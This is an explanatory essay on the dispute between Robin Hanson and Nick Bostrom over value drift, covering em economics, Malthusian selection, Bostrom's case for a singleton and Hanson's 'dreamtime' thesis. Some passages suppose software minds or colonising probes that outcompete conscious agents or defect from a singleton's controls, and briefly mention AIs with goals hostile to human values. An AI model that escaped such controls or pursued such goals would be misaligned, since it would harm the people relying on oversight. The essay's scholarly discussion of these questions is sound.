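# Accepting or resisting value drift under decentralized competition: the dispute between Robin Hanson and Nick Bostrom

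## What the two authors agree on

Value drift is change over time in what the people or other agents of a society want for its own sake, whatever the cause. Robin Hanson and Nick Bostrom both write about the long-term future and expect a great deal of value drift. Hanson is an economist at George Mason University who, according to the university web page *Robin D. Hanson*, was also a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute until it closed in 2024. Bostrom is a philosopher who worked at the same institute and wrote *Superintelligence* (2014) and *Deep Utopia* (2024). Both think unrestrained competition among future minds would change what those minds value, but they disagree about whether people should accept the change or organise to stop it.

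Most of the argument concerns minds that run as software. An emulation, or em, is a software copy of a particular human brain that thinks and acts as the original would. Anyone with blank hardware could make more copies of it. Hanson and Bostrom's earlier texts use the word "upload". No em of a human being exists. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom 2004) describes a process in which technicians would freeze and slice a brain, scan the slices, and use the images to build a map of the neurons and their connections for a computer to run. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994) compares this to moving a program to a new kind of machine, which a programmer who knows the language can do without understanding the program. Hanson assumed that ems would arrive before human-level artificial intelligence. The argument about competition does not depend on that order, and Bostrom also applied it to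 artificial intelligences.

A trait is adaptive if it tends to increase the number or influence of those who have it, whether or not the trait is good. The fitness function is the rule that determines which kinds of agent multiply. It depends partly on nature and partly on institutions, so a law that pays parents for each child or taxes the copying of ems changes it.

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a moral code that everyone enforced on everyone else would qualify. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach. The alternative is a multipolar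 world, which has several independent powers and none above them.

### Four ways that values change

Values can change through reflection and new facts, through adjustment to new circumstances, through selection among agents who already differ, and through random movement. A remedy for one of these causes may do nothing about another. Suppose, for example, that people in some country want much larger or smaller families than their great-grandparents did.

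A couple may revise its ideal because it learns that nearly all children now survive to adulthood, or because it finds a good argument about what parents owe a child. If the great-grandparents would have revised theirs on the same grounds, there is little reason to resist the change. Anyone who doubts the new attitude can check the facts and the reasoning.

People's wants may also have changed because their circumstances did. Children who helped on the farm become an expense in a city flat, and after two generations small families feel natural. This can happen without anyone learning anything about what is good. Someone who dislikes the result can try to change the circumstances, such as the price of housing, and hope that wants change too. Hanson thinks this process is very common. The introduction to *The Age of Em* (2016), his book-length forecast of a society of ems, attributes new habits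 and attitudes less to moral progress than most readers would, and more to people adapting to new situations. If he is right, much of what people take to be reflection is adaptation, and they have less reason to see their current views as an improvement on older ones.

Selection can change a population's values without anyone changing their mind. The Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect, oppose birth control, and Bostrom reports that the average Hutterite woman gives birth to nine children. If every child survived, stayed and married within the sect, its numbers would multiply by four and a half each generation. At that rate, a group that began as one person in a million would take fewer than ten generations to match the size of a majority that has two children per couple. Cheaper housing for the majority would hardly affect this trend. Persuading young Hutterites to leave would help more, though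 Bostrom (2009) notes that the sect has kept growing despite high rates of defection. To reverse the trend, a society would have to change the fitness function, which determines who multiplies.

Finally, norms about family size may change at random. One generation copies a fashion from a celebrated household, the next copies it slightly inaccurately, and the resulting norm has no argument behind it and gives no advantage in any environment. More accurate teaching might keep such a norm from changing. Competition among groups with different norms might eliminate the bad ones, but Hanson, in his later writing on "cultural drift", worries that it no longer does.

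Real cases mix selection and adjustment. A commenter on *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, an online discussion, doubted that the Amish and Mennonites will come to dominate within two centuries, because groups change as they grow and might rediscover liberal values. Selection would enlarge the group, and adjustment would then change what its members want. The prediction from the Hutterite arithmetic therefore depends on how well the sect passes on its attitudes, which human children inherit imperfectly.

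### Wants out of step with selection

Both authors start from the observation that people today do not behave as one would expect from selection. Bostrom calls this "evolutionary disequilibrium". A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate sperm to every bank that would take it, and a woman with the same aim would donate eggs, but hardly anyone does this. Couples in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support, even though welfare programmes would keep alive any children they could not support themselves. Bostrom's explanation is that people never evolved much desire for reproductive success itself. They evolved desires for sex and for rearing children, which led them to reproduce enough before birth control existed.

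Bostrom expects that the gap would close if technology and social organisation stood still. People might evolve a direct wish for offspring or an instinctive dislike of contraception. Beliefs that favour large families might spread and close the gap sooner. Bostrom cites a 2001 twin study as evidence that beliefs already affect fertility. In that study, Roman Catholic women had about 20 per cent higher reproductive fitness than women of other religions, and university-educated women had 35 per cent lower fitness than those with less than seven years of schooling. These figures show that fertility varies with outlook, but not that children keep their parents' outlook, which selection also requires.

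Hanson had reached the same view ten years earlier. In the 1994 article, Hanson calls Europe's declining populations a "temporary aberration" that arose because the environment changed faster than human values could. A few centuries of rising wealth cover only about a dozen generations. Hanson later named the present era the "dreamtime", when wealth and rapid change let people act on false beliefs and non-adaptive values. The phrase still appears in a 2025 interview, The Generalist's *Modern Meditations*, alongside Hanson's newer concern with falling fertility.

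The idea that values can lag behind circumstances also has support outside this dispute. The Harvard economist Nunn (2022) argues that relying on tradition can be an effective way to make decisions and still produce "mismatch", because inherited traits change slowly and may not suit a new environment. This argument makes such a lag unsurprising but leaves open how it will end.

### The return of the Malthusian condition

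Average income rises only while output grows faster than population. Thomas Malthus argued around 1800 that this could not last without some check on births, since workers with more income would raise more children, whose labour would push wages down again. In the resulting Malthusian condition, population grows as fast as output and income stays near subsistence. Average income has instead risen over the last two hundred years. Bostrom gives two reasons: human wants are in disequilibrium, and humans reproduce slowly. A couple can have about one child a year, and the child needs roughly fifteen years to reach sexual maturity.

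Ems would remove the biological delay at once. A copy starts as an adult with the original's skills, and Bostrom suggests that a population of ems could double in days or less. Hanson expects an em economy to double every few weeks, but population could still outgrow it. If output doubled every three weeks and population every three days, then after three weeks output would have doubled, population would have grown 128-fold, and income per head would have fallen to a sixty-fourth of its starting level. In practice, copying would slow before then to the rate at which factories could build new hardware, because an em that cannot pay for its hardware cannot run.

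Hanson's 1994 article illustrates the mechanism with an em who works as a contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, and she agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which depends on what it could earn. While lawyers' wages stay above her minimum, she can keep agreeing, and the copies can even borrow the price of their hardware and repay it from wages. Each new copy adds to the supply of lawyers, so the wage falls until it reaches the lowest that any em lawyer will accept. Even if most ems refuse to copy themselves on these terms, the few who agree will soon make up most of the profession.

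The same process selects values. The ems who multiply are capable people who will work for little and who value life even when it is hard, and a copy inherits its original's attitudes far more reliably than a child inherits a parent's. Lenders would speed up this selection by looking for such people. Hanson thought selection on human values was too slow to matter much among biological people, but among ems it would again keep pace with the rest of history. *The Age of Em* estimates that once a thousand people's scans compete for jobs and a thousand useful adjustments to their minds are available, nearly all wages fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of the hardware and its supporting utilities.

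Bostrom returned to the subject in 2014. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, describes how the population of software minds would grow until limited resources stopped it if each new mind drew on a common pool. It also gives a possible remedy, requiring parents to endow their offspring from their own funds. That rule would protect a welfare fund, but it would not protect wages in Hanson's example, where the lawyer's copies live on their earnings rather than on a fund.

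History supports the Malthusian model less than its users sometimes suppose. *The Age of Em* holds that Malthusian wages described most human beings before industry. *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), a post on a history blog, replies that world population has grown more or less continuously since farming began, without ever stalling, so the Malthusian long run is too long to matter much. This is a fair objection to treating the past as proof of the model, but it is weaker against the forecast, because the run was so long in large part due to slow human reproduction. A sceptical discussion of Hanson's book on Econlib, an economics site, concedes this point. It says the model has been a "colossal failure" for biological humans for centuries but will apply once people can copy minds like software.

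Hanson's 2009 essay *This is the Dream Time* argues that even slow economic growth cannot continue indefinitely. If income doubled only once a century, it would double 10,000 times in a million years, growing by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹⁰, which Hanson rounds to 10³⁰⁰⁰. The galaxy has roughly 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support about 10²⁹⁴⁰ times the output of the entire present economy. The growth factor would pass the number of atoms after 233 doublings, or a little over 23,000 years. A companion calculation by Hanson, quoted in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth*, uses the actual doubling time of about fifteen years and gets a factor of 10²⁰⁰ in ten thousand years.

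Bostrom points out that an unchecked population would eventually outgrow its resources even if it settled other galaxies. The population would grow exponentially, while a civilisation spreading in all directions at the speed of light would gain resources only as a power of elapsed time.

The main objection to the atom-counting came from Econlib (2009), which argued that economics is about value rather than matter, and that if people accept vivid virtual goods in place of real ones, a shortage of atoms need not stop anyone from growing richer. Hanson replied that after ten thousand years at present growth rates, each atom would have to support the equivalent of 10¹⁴⁰ people at today's standard of living, or one person living 10¹⁴⁰ times better. A second Econlib post (2009) answered with a universe containing only one person and a superb virtual reality machine that lets that person live as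 a god. The example suggests that matter may set no clear limit on one mind's satisfaction. It does still limit the number of minds, because each one needs hardware and energy. A lineage that uses its hardware to make copies will outgrow one that uses it for better virtual experiences, so the objection bears mostly on how pleasant life near subsistence might be.

*Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, a forum post replying to Hanson, lists other ways to avoid a Malthusian future, including a world government that controls population and defences strong enough to let individual nations limit their own populations safely. A respondent in the comments, apparently Hanson, agreed that strong borders might keep incomes high within such nations but denied that this would ensure a high median income worldwide. The respondent also admitted having no proof that future physics will limit the value obtainable from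 an atom, and called this forecast a best estimate.

Hanson and Bostrom did not reach all of these views independently. Bostrom's 2004 paper cites Hanson's 1994 article for the economics of ems and thanks him for comments, so their agreement should not count as two separate findings. *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), a blog essay on Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, reaches a similar view by assuming only that rates of reproduction differ and that heritable traits affect them. It argues that one exponentially growing lineage could then restart competition for everybody, including those with no interest in reproducing, and that today's low birth rates may be a "temporary lull".

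Both authors also predict subsistence incomes unless society imposes controls. Hanson's 2009 essay makes the exception for "strong central controls", and Bostrom makes it for limits on reproduction. *The Age of Em* adds that global coordination could restrict copying, but that this would require strong surveillance that would be hard to manage.

Hanson and Bostrom share these premises but disagree on four points. Hanson expects our descendants to seem no stranger to us than we would to our own ancestors, while Bostrom thinks values could change so much that nothing people now care about survives. Bostrom fears that competition may eliminate consciousness, or the play, love and art that make life worth living, while Hanson expects it to preserve minds that find their own lives worthwhile. Bostrom argues that only a singleton could steer the process, but Hanson considers the power this would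 require more dangerous than the drift. Finally, they disagree about whether it would be a loss at all if our descendants flourished by values other than ours.

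## Bostrom's case for steering evolution

Bostrom made his case for resisting value drift in *The Future of Human Evolution*, which he circulated as a draft in 2001 and published in 2004. He begins with the view he opposes, which he calls "Panglossian" after the optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*. Panglossians think the past gives good reason to expect evolution, whether biological, cultural or technological, to keep moving in desirable directions. They point out that unconscious organisms gave rise to creatures with minds, language and reason, and that over the past few centuries people have gained longer lives, more knowledge and better tools.

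Bostrom has two objections. The first is that the success so far may have been luck. Suppose that life dies out on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it appears, before any beings there can wonder about their origins. Everyone who does wonder lives on one of the remaining planets and looks back on a long record of success. They would see the same record if life nearly always succeeded, so the record does not favour either hypothesis. This is an observation selection effect, because only planets with observers supply any evidence. Bostrom allows that studying the details of evolutionary history might overcome this effect, and he cites Hanson among others who have worked on the problem.

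His second objection is that a trend can stop even if it was inevitable while it lasted. A girl who has grown taller every year for fifteen years will not keep growing for another fifteen. The rest of the paper develops this objection. Bostrom leaves aside sudden catastrophes and any return to simpler forms of life, because he wants to show that life could go on becoming more complex and intelligent while everything of value disappeared from it. He presents this as a possibility rather than a prediction, and wants readers to give up their confidence that it won't happen.

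### The argument in outline

Bostrom wants to protect agents he calls "eudaemonic", which are conscious and pursue activities such as play, love and art for their own sake. His argument amounts to the following steps, though he does not number them.

1. Consciousness and activities such as play were adaptive in past environments, and new technology may create an environment in which they are not.
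2. Suppose that this happens, so that without intervention other agents multiply faster than eudaemonic ones.
3. Eudaemonic agents will then either die out or end up with far fewer resources than they could have had. Both outcomes are disasters.
4. Only two measures could prevent this: stopping the faster-multiplying agents from arising, or changing the fitness function so that eudaemonic agents do well.
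5. Nobody can rely on stopping the other agents from arising.
6. A free market would not change the fitness function in the way required.
7. A power that changes the fitness function only in its own territory will lose out to powers that do not.
8. Therefore, if the supposition in step 2 is true, only a singleton could prevent the disaster.

### The mindless outsourcers

Bostrom supports the first step with two scenarios. In one, people upload their minds and make many copies. Neuroscience and artificial intelligence advance until technicians can isolate single mental abilities, or modules, and connect modules from different uploads. Modules that follow a common standard work together more easily and earn more, so standards spread, and some modules specialise in translating between standards.

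Uploads then begin to outsource mental tasks they used to do themselves. An upload that needs arithmetic only for its accounts can rent an arithmetic module by the hour. It can also hire a language module, and eventually an executive module that examines its goals and manages its affairs better than it could. Some uploads prefer to do these things themselves, as some people today like to knit their own cardigans, but they are less efficient and lose out to the others over time. The survivors may be single modules, huge colonies of modules, or systems as complex as a human mind but built quite differently.

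The scenario depends on the human-type mind ceasing to be an efficient unit, and Bostrom admits that it might remain one. A mathematics module may work well only with a language module tailored to it, and common standards may prove unworkable. He cites the economics of the firm as relevant background, particularly Ronald Coase's 1937 article on why firms exist. A company could buy every service from outside, but it keeps many in house because finding suppliers and writing contracts is costly. A mind might do its own arithmetic for similar reasons. But Bostrom argues that human minds may be the best design only under the constraints of human neurology. Once engineers can copy modules at will and send large amounts of data between parts of different brains, a different design may be better.

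The scenario also depends on the new systems lacking consciousness, an assumption for which Bostrom offers less support. He compares them to corporations and nation states, which are highly complex but which most people do not think have any consciousness beyond that of their members. He also says that a neurosurgeon who removes a diseased module from a brain does not seem to harm the module. These comparisons show that complexity and intelligence do not guarantee a being whose welfare matters, but they do not show that an executive module able to weigh a person's goals would feel nothing. Bostrom concludes only that we can imagine a very advanced society with nobody in it to benefit from its wealth. *Takeoff & Takeover* (Raemon, 2022) credits him with a well-known image for such a society, "a Disneyland with no children".

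Bostrom objects to this scenario because its machines would be of the wrong kind, not because they would replace biological minds. He thinks it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon.

### All work and no fun

In the other scenario the workers stay conscious, but their lives contain almost nothing worth having. Bostrom lists humour, love, games, art, sex, dancing, conversation, philosophy, food, friendship, parenting and sport among the things that people enjoy for their own sake. The inclination towards them was adaptive in the human past, but in future the fittest might be those who do repetitive work without a break, "improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

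Hanson's example of the copied lawyer shows how this could happen. If wages have fallen to the cost of hardware, a lawyer who spends two hours a day dancing cannot pay for as many copies as an otherwise identical lawyer who works during those hours. The profession can fill up with people who do not dance even if the dancer never changes her mind about dancing. Bostrom considers whether such activities might survive as costly displays of wealth or ability, but finds this too uncertain to rely on.

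This scenario assumes less than the first because it doesn't depend on which systems are conscious. It does assume that drudgery is the most productive way for a conscious mind to live, a claim Bostrom qualifies with "perhaps".

### Losing everything and losing ground

Bostrom distinguishes two meanings of "outcompeted." In biology, it usually means that one kind of organism takes over another's resources until the other dies out. In the second sense, eudaemonic agents might survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the population and of the world's wealth keeps falling.

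The second outcome can look quite comfortable to those living through it. Suppose eudaemonic agents and their rivals start with equal wealth, but the eudaemonic agents' wealth grows at 2 per cent a year and their rivals' at 3 per cent. After 500 years the eudaemonic agents are about 20,000 times richer than when they started, but their share of the total has fallen from a half to less than 1 per cent.

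Bostrom still calls this a disaster, because of the lost opportunity. He compares the fitness-maximisers to a fire that consumes space, sunlight and matter which eudaemonic agents would have put to better use. Strict property rights might protect whatever the eudaemonic agents already own, but most of the universe has no owner. The eudaemonic agents could try to settle some of it, but their rivals, which are assumed to be more efficient, would get there first. Bostrom relies on Hanson's model in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) for the dynamics of that race.

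Bostrom says the aim is to maximise the total resources that eudaemonic agents hold, or at least to keep that total from reaching zero. A fall in their share is therefore bad only if it leaves them with less than they could otherwise have had. Robots that own property and feel nothing could be welcome if they increased the total that eudaemonic agents hold, even though they would reduce the eudaemonic share.

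The third step of the argument therefore rests on an ethical view as well as a forecast. Bostrom's website describes his paper *Astronomical Waste* in similar terms, treating the energy now pouring out of stars as a resource that an advanced civilisation could have used to support worthwhile lives. Readers who agree will regard a universe that is 99 per cent drudgery as an enormous loss, however well the remaining 1 per cent live. Those who care mainly that good lives continue somewhere, in reasonable numbers, have grounds to fear only extinction. To persuade them, Bostrom has to show that the eudaemonic agents could not hold on to what they have, but he says only that it is "questionable" whether they could do so in the long run.

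### Why prevention fails

Some people choosing to live well would not be enough to change the outcome. Those who pursued fitness instead would multiply, even if they began as a small minority. The first remedy Bostrom considers is to prevent such a minority from ever appearing.

Advanced technology would make part of this easy. Uploads could check each copy against the original several times before running it. Engineers could encrypt the control systems of self-replicating machines so that almost any random change would destroy the machine instead of altering it. Even biological parents could screen embryos for unwanted mutations, or use cloning to avoid reshuffling genes.

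New kinds of agent can also arise without copying errors. Uploads that share modules might combine them with unexpected effects. People who enhance their abilities, or simply grow up and learn, may develop ambitions that nobody could have detected at the start, and new ideas can also lead them to such ambitions. To prevent all of this, a society might have to ban experiments, enhancement and social reorganisation. Bostrom regards such a "fossilized" world as undesirable in itself.

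He adds that prevention would come too late, because some people alive today would upload if they could, make many copies of themselves, and gladly give up leisure to make more. Prevention would require removing these people from the population, and he sees no practical and ethical way to do that. He keeps prevention as an auxiliary measure for specific and foreseeable dangers, such as powerful artificial intelligences with goals hostile to human values.

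### Changing who multiplies

The remaining remedy is to change the fitness function. Bostrom proposes that people shape it deliberately, for uploads and organisations as well as biological families. He rejects the description of this as helping the weak and unfit, because institutions already help to set the fitness function. Many agents without eudaemonic traits would be harmless or useful, so most could be left alone. Only those that reduce the room available to eudaemonic agents would need restraint.

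Bostrom prefers taxing outsourcing and subsidising eudaemonic minds to banning outsourcing. A ban would be the simplest policy, but it would be very wasteful, because by assumption outsourcing is the most efficient way to do many jobs. If an outsourced system produces 150 units in some job for every 100 that an integrated, human-like mind produces, a tax of one third on its output leaves it with 100 and removes the advantage. In a job where it produces 300 units, it keeps 200 after tax, so employers will still use it. The tax therefore confines outsourcing to the jobs where it gains most, and the revenue can help pay for the subsidies.

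The obvious objection from economics is that people should not need a subsidy for what they enjoy, such as play, because they can spend their own money on it. Societies do not usually tax investment to encourage people to consume more today, and one could see outsourcing as an investment whose returns pay for eudaemonic living later. Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that this would happen in a free market.

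The first concerns property rights. Agents who become immensely powerful may rob the eudaemonic agents through a coup, many small thefts, or laws they persuade governments to pass in their favour. Eudaemonic agents could steal too, but Bostrom expects them to lose more than they gain because they are less productive. Even if property rights were perfectly enforced, the unowned resources of space would go to whoever reached them first.

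The second is that preferences may change. Eudaemonic agents might lose their taste for such a life, or have offspring who never acquire it. If one in a thousand eudaemonic lineages changed in this way each generation and none changed back, just over a third would remain eudaemonic after 1,000 generations, and fewer than 1 per cent after 5,000. Bostrom suggests that uploads could slow this loss with "safety pacts". Before modifying its mind, an upload would give trusted agents, perhaps including an unmodified copy of itself, the power to reverse the change if they judged that the original would have disapproved.

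The third is that the survival of eudaemonic agents is a public good, which benefits everyone who wants it whether or not they paid for it. A million people may want eudaemonic agents to exist in the distant future. Each can see that one contribution makes almost no difference, so each spends the money on something else and the eudaemonic agents disappear. All of them might have preferred paying into a compulsory "conservation fund".

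These are familiar reasons for having a government. An ordinary state can enforce property rights and collect taxes for a public good. Shifts in preferences are harder to deal with, but a state could subsidise shifts in the opposite direction. So far, none of these reasons requires a world government.

### A detour through war

Before he argues for such a world order, Bostrom considers what would happen if property rights broke down altogether and agents fought over resources. He doubts that eudaemonic agents, though less efficient, would have to die out as less efficient plants or animals would, or suppress their love of play to survive. He thinks the fighting probably would not pit eudaemonic agents against everyone else, because intelligent agents can bargain and would form alliances that included both kinds.

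Human alliances shift, but more advanced agents might be able to prove that their commitments were permanent, for example by letting allies scan their minds and make their motives unchangeable. Rival coalitions would then bid for the support of agents who had not yet joined one. Some eudaemonic agents would strike good bargains with the coalition that eventually won, and they would be permanently safe because its members could not change sides.

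Bostrom thus concedes that eudaemonic agents could survive without anyone planning it. But he replies that the war would be wasteful and dangerous, and notes that the story assumes nobody uses a weapon capable of killing everyone. He adds that the victorious alliance would be a kind of singleton, because it would enforce basic laws on all its members and face no outside rival. He concludes that it would be better to create a singleton directly.

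### Why only a singleton

A single country could tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds within its borders. Unless these policies raised its total output, it would produce less than a country that cared only about output. Selection would "reemerge at a higher level", among countries instead of individuals. Countries that protected eudaemonic agents would become marginal or extinct, or would give up the policy. Bostrom adds that a government might cut back early if it expected to fall behind. The process could be quick with uploads, which can multiply in days. A singleton can accept lower output because it has no competitors.

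The argument is weakest where it infers that a country that produces less will lose out. A slower country loses its territory only if faster rivals can take it. The online discussion of non-Malthusian futures described above suggested that defence might be strong enough to protect nations that limit their own populations. In that case, a eudaemonic country could last indefinitely, though its share of the world's resources would shrink. Bostrom would still call that a disaster because of the lost opportunity, but a reader who fears only extinction would not need a singleton to prevent it.

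In a comment thread under *Superintelligence 18*, a summary from the reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book, one participant proposed a different escape, which was to treat each upload and all its copies as a single "citizen unit" with one legal identity, a fixed number of votes and a guaranteed income. A unit that copied itself would have to support the copies from its own budget, so a prudent unit could stay rich whatever its neighbours did. Another participant objected that efficient units, which spend more on work and competition, would threaten the rest by military, political or other means. The proposer answered by assuming a monopoly of power that enforced the law. The critic replied that any system is feasible on that assumption, and that it leads back to a singleton. The exchange supports Bostrom on the point that rules protecting the less competitive need an enforcer whom the more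 competitive cannot overpower. It does not settle whether there must be only one such enforcer, which depends on how well several could defend themselves.

Part of the claim's strength comes from how broadly Bostrom defines "singleton." In his 2005 note on singletons, he says their one essential property is the ability to solve global coordination problems. His examples include a superintelligent machine that the people living under it would hardly notice, and even a world in which all advanced cultures have converged on the same basic values. If anything that solves global coordination problems counts as a singleton, it follows almost by definition that only a singleton could solve this one. Bostrom still has to establish that the problem is global, and for that he relies on the claim that local protection fails. Because the definition is so broad, his conclusion also does not call for world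 government in particular. He thinks a singleton could be quite minimal, leaving room for many ways of life and intervening only when some development threatened its constitution.

In a footnote to the 2004 paper, Bostrom also considers how a singleton could control settlements in other galaxies, which it could not police from home. He suggests giving every colonising probe a basic desire to obey the singleton's laws, including a law that its offspring must share that desire. Checks would become stricter as technology improved, so that the chance of defection approached zero. This may not be enough, because the number of probes also grows. If the number doubled each generation while the failure rate halved, the expected number of defectors per generation would stay the same, and one defector with a faster-growing lineage could restart the competition. The proposal also requires probes to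 pass on their values faithfully, which Bostrom thought eudaemonic agents could not count on doing. It is more likely to work with simple probes than with people who learn and change. Bostrom adds that a singleton could delay large-scale colonisation until it had solved the problem.

### How much the conclusion claims

Bostrom argues that if evolution leads to the dystopian outcomes by default, a singleton is the only way to avoid them. He says "we have no strong reason either for or against this assumption", so someone could accept the argument and still think it unlikely that future competition will favour unconscious or joyless agents.

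Bostrom also says that even if the default outcome is dystopian and a singleton is the only long-run remedy, which policies make sense now is a separate question, because a singleton has its own dangers, including permanent worldwide oppression. The 2004 paper is therefore a stronger argument against complacency than for world government. It still gives an undecided reader some reason to keep the option of coordination open, since uploads could multiply too quickly for people to wait and see where competition was heading.

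### The argument in *Superintelligence*

Bostrom returned to these ideas in chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* (2014), where he considers what would happen if no single agent took control after machine intelligence arrived. According to *Superintelligence 18*, the chapter repeats both dystopian possibilities and the warning that evolution need not lead to improvement.

The book gives more attention to how the workers would live. Employers might find it convenient to copy an emulation for one task and then switch the copy off, and selection might favour minds that accept conditions close to slavery. Bostrom described a drudgery scenario in 2004, but in the book he treats it as an open question whether such workers would be miserable. He considers how people feel about work today, whether selection would favour those who enjoy it, whether happiness makes anyone more productive, and how much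 it would help to be free of injury and other present sources of unhappiness.

In Chapter 11, Bostrom also writes that most biological humans could be idle and very poor, living on small savings or state subsidies in a world whose medicine and entertainment they could not afford. The reading-group summary calls this unlikely, arguing that humans who owned some capital would do quite well as long as others did not steal it or trick them out of it and their population did not grow too fast. The disagreement depends on whether property would be secure, which was Bostrom's first doubt about the free market. He ends the chapter by asking whether a world of many powers might later become a singleton.

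### Bostrom's current position

In 2005 Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. He pointed to the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nations and international bodies. Hanson expects a multipolar outcome, and *Superintelligence 17* describes him as perhaps the loudest proponent of that forecast.

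The evidence for Bostrom's current view is mostly indirect. A 2026 copy of his website still includes the 2004 paper among his selected works and still states its conclusion that, under certain conditions, a globally coordinated effort to control evolution would be the only possible remedy. This suggests he has not abandoned the claim, but an old summary on a website is weak evidence that he actively supports it. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) instead asks what would give life meaning if people had developed superintelligence safely and used it well.

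Bostrom's most relevant recent proposal is for one or more companies to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) under government regulation, with shares open to investors around the world (*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, 2025). He takes no position on whether one company would be better than several. Even a single company would not be a singleton, because the host government could block its products and other states could regulate them at home. He doubts that a project run by the United Nations is practical, since those who now hold power would have little reason to accept it and international bodies are often slow. In a preface for the online forum LessWrong, Bostrom says that he does not hold the model with a very high level of conviction and developed it so that people could compare it with other options.

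Bostrom's 2004 reasoning reappears in one passage of his 2025 proposal. If there are several AGI companies, he writes, one may decline to develop a product that it believes would harm society, and another "may fill the gap". He sees this as a reason to prefer a single company, or very few, if the goal is for the leading developer to have real influence over the results. His position on property has changed somewhat. The 2004 paper listed imperfect enforcement of property rights as a reason to distrust the market. The 2025 proposal relies on existing property law because it may be more robust than institutions invented for the purpose, and it spreads ownership among powerful people and governments so that they have a stake in upholding that law. The two positions are compatible, since the proposal covers the period in which people build AGI and the 2004 paper concerns a much later future.

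## Hanson's case for accepting descendants unlike us

Hanson has made his case in blog posts, essays and recorded conversations over more than fifteen years, whereas Bostrom argued his in a single paper. Hanson's emphasis has changed over that time. In 2009 he described the present as a short exception between two long ages in which behaviour suits circumstances. From 2012 he argued that people who fear artificial minds are mostly afraid of the future in general, and would object to their own distant descendants for the same reasons.

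### The exceptional present

*This is the Dream Time* takes its title from Aboriginal belief, in which the events of the dreamtime establish the values, symbols and laws of society. The name suits Hanson's view that people today act on dreams and that their actions may bind everyone who comes later.

In the essay, Hanson compares our era with the distant past and the distant future. He expects that our distant descendants, if free to go where they like and become what they like, will spread through space, redesign their minds and bodies, and split into many local economies and cultures. He expects most of them to live near subsistence and the few who can afford it to be immortal. By then, he thinks, they will have discovered nearly everything worth knowing and will be able to inspect their own minds completely.

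Hanson thinks these descendants will have much in common with our hunting ancestors, who also lived for ages near subsistence in a vast, fragmented world, with slow growth and rare contact with strange peoples. Those ancestors were ignorant of much, but their illusions seldom did them serious harm, and their behaviour mostly suited their world. The likeness therefore concerns how people live and how well their behaviour fits their surroundings, not what they want. Descendants with redesigned minds could resemble foragers in these respects and still have aims that no forager would understand.

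People today resemble their descendants in having wide knowledge and living far from wild nature. They differ in having very fast growth and a global culture, but Hanson thinks it matters more that they live by "consequential delusions", which he defines as "wildly false beliefs and non-adaptive values that matter".

He lists seven causes, of which wealth is the most obvious. A subsistence farmer who plants by a bad theory of the weather may starve, while an office worker can believe the same theory for life and lose nothing. Knowledge has also grown so fast and changed so much that many people think anything is possible and hesitate to call any belief a delusion.

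Other causes involve old habits of showing off. Hanson believes that humans evolved to deceive themselves about their motives to impress each other. They think they pay doctors to make their relatives well, when they are also paying to show that they care. Such delusions did little harm in the world where they evolved, but they do more harm in a world that keeps changing. Our ancestors had few physical goods that lasted long, so the best way to save the gains of a good season was to win allies and a reputation. People therefore evolved to spend more on charity, medicine, morals and patriotism when life was easy. The whole modern era is easy by ancestral standards, which makes the habit stronger.

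Hanson also distinguishes a "near" mode of thought, suited to immediate practical problems, from a "far" mode, which people use for distant and abstract matters and which evolved largely to make a good impression. A large, connected world requires more far thinking. The next cause is drugs and art, which lower people's guard, and the last is persuasion. Our ancestors listened to stories round a campfire now and then, in safe surroundings, but people today hear stories and arguments all day from specialists, who tend to tell them what they or the specialists' patrons want to hear.

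These are hypotheses from evolutionary psychology, and the essay gives no measurements to support them. Some of its examples reflect Hanson's own opinions. He expects descendants to be amazed that people preferred democracy, because he thinks it favors the fleeting thoughts of the median voter over the considered judgement of experts. One reader replied that experts would be no less deluded, since they have agendas too. If delusion is as common as Hanson says, experts who forecast the far future may also be deluded.

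### "Basically happy"

Hanson says that descendants living near subsistence will be "basically happy", but the essay gives no argument for this. Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty?* (2017) cites surveys in which people living in poverty reject the romantic view of life on very little, so Hanson cannot simply appeal to the contentment of today's poor. The surveys do not refute him, because selection shaped the minds of people today for other conditions, while his descendants' minds would suit their own. Subsistence here also means only the income at which population stops growing, which can be well above hunger. Hanson still needs a reason to think that a mind well suited to its circumstances also enjoys them, because the tireless workers in Bostrom's drudgery scenario suit their circumstances perfectly but may not enjoy them.

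*Behold the Pale Child Escaping Moloch's Mad Maze*, an online essay, quotes Hanson's forecast and draws a much darker picture from it. The essay describes descendants living in "an endless war of all against all" and our epoch as a "relative oasis" of mercy for the weak and deluded. Hanson does not predict war on that scale, and he expects universal destruction to be far harder in the distant future than now. But apart from his assurance about happiness, the forecast gives readers little reason to welcome it.

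A commenter on Hanson's essay questioned another of its assumptions, that descendants will be free to have as many offspring as they like. Whoever is in charge will probably restrict reproduction wherever it causes trouble, and some descendants may not want to reproduce at all. Limited reproduction, like strong borders, could keep some regions rich without raising incomes everywhere.

### The advocates who fail

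The essay ends by imagining how our descendants may remember us. They may say that history "hung by a precarious thread" on a few choices about how to coordinate on dangers such as nuclear weapons, global warming, bioterror or rampaging robots. Delusions might have led people to do something wonderful or horrible that permanently changed later generations' options. Hanson expects the most dramatic stories to be tragedies about people of the dreamtime who foresaw the "slow stable adaptive eons" ahead and tried passionately, but failed, to prevent them.

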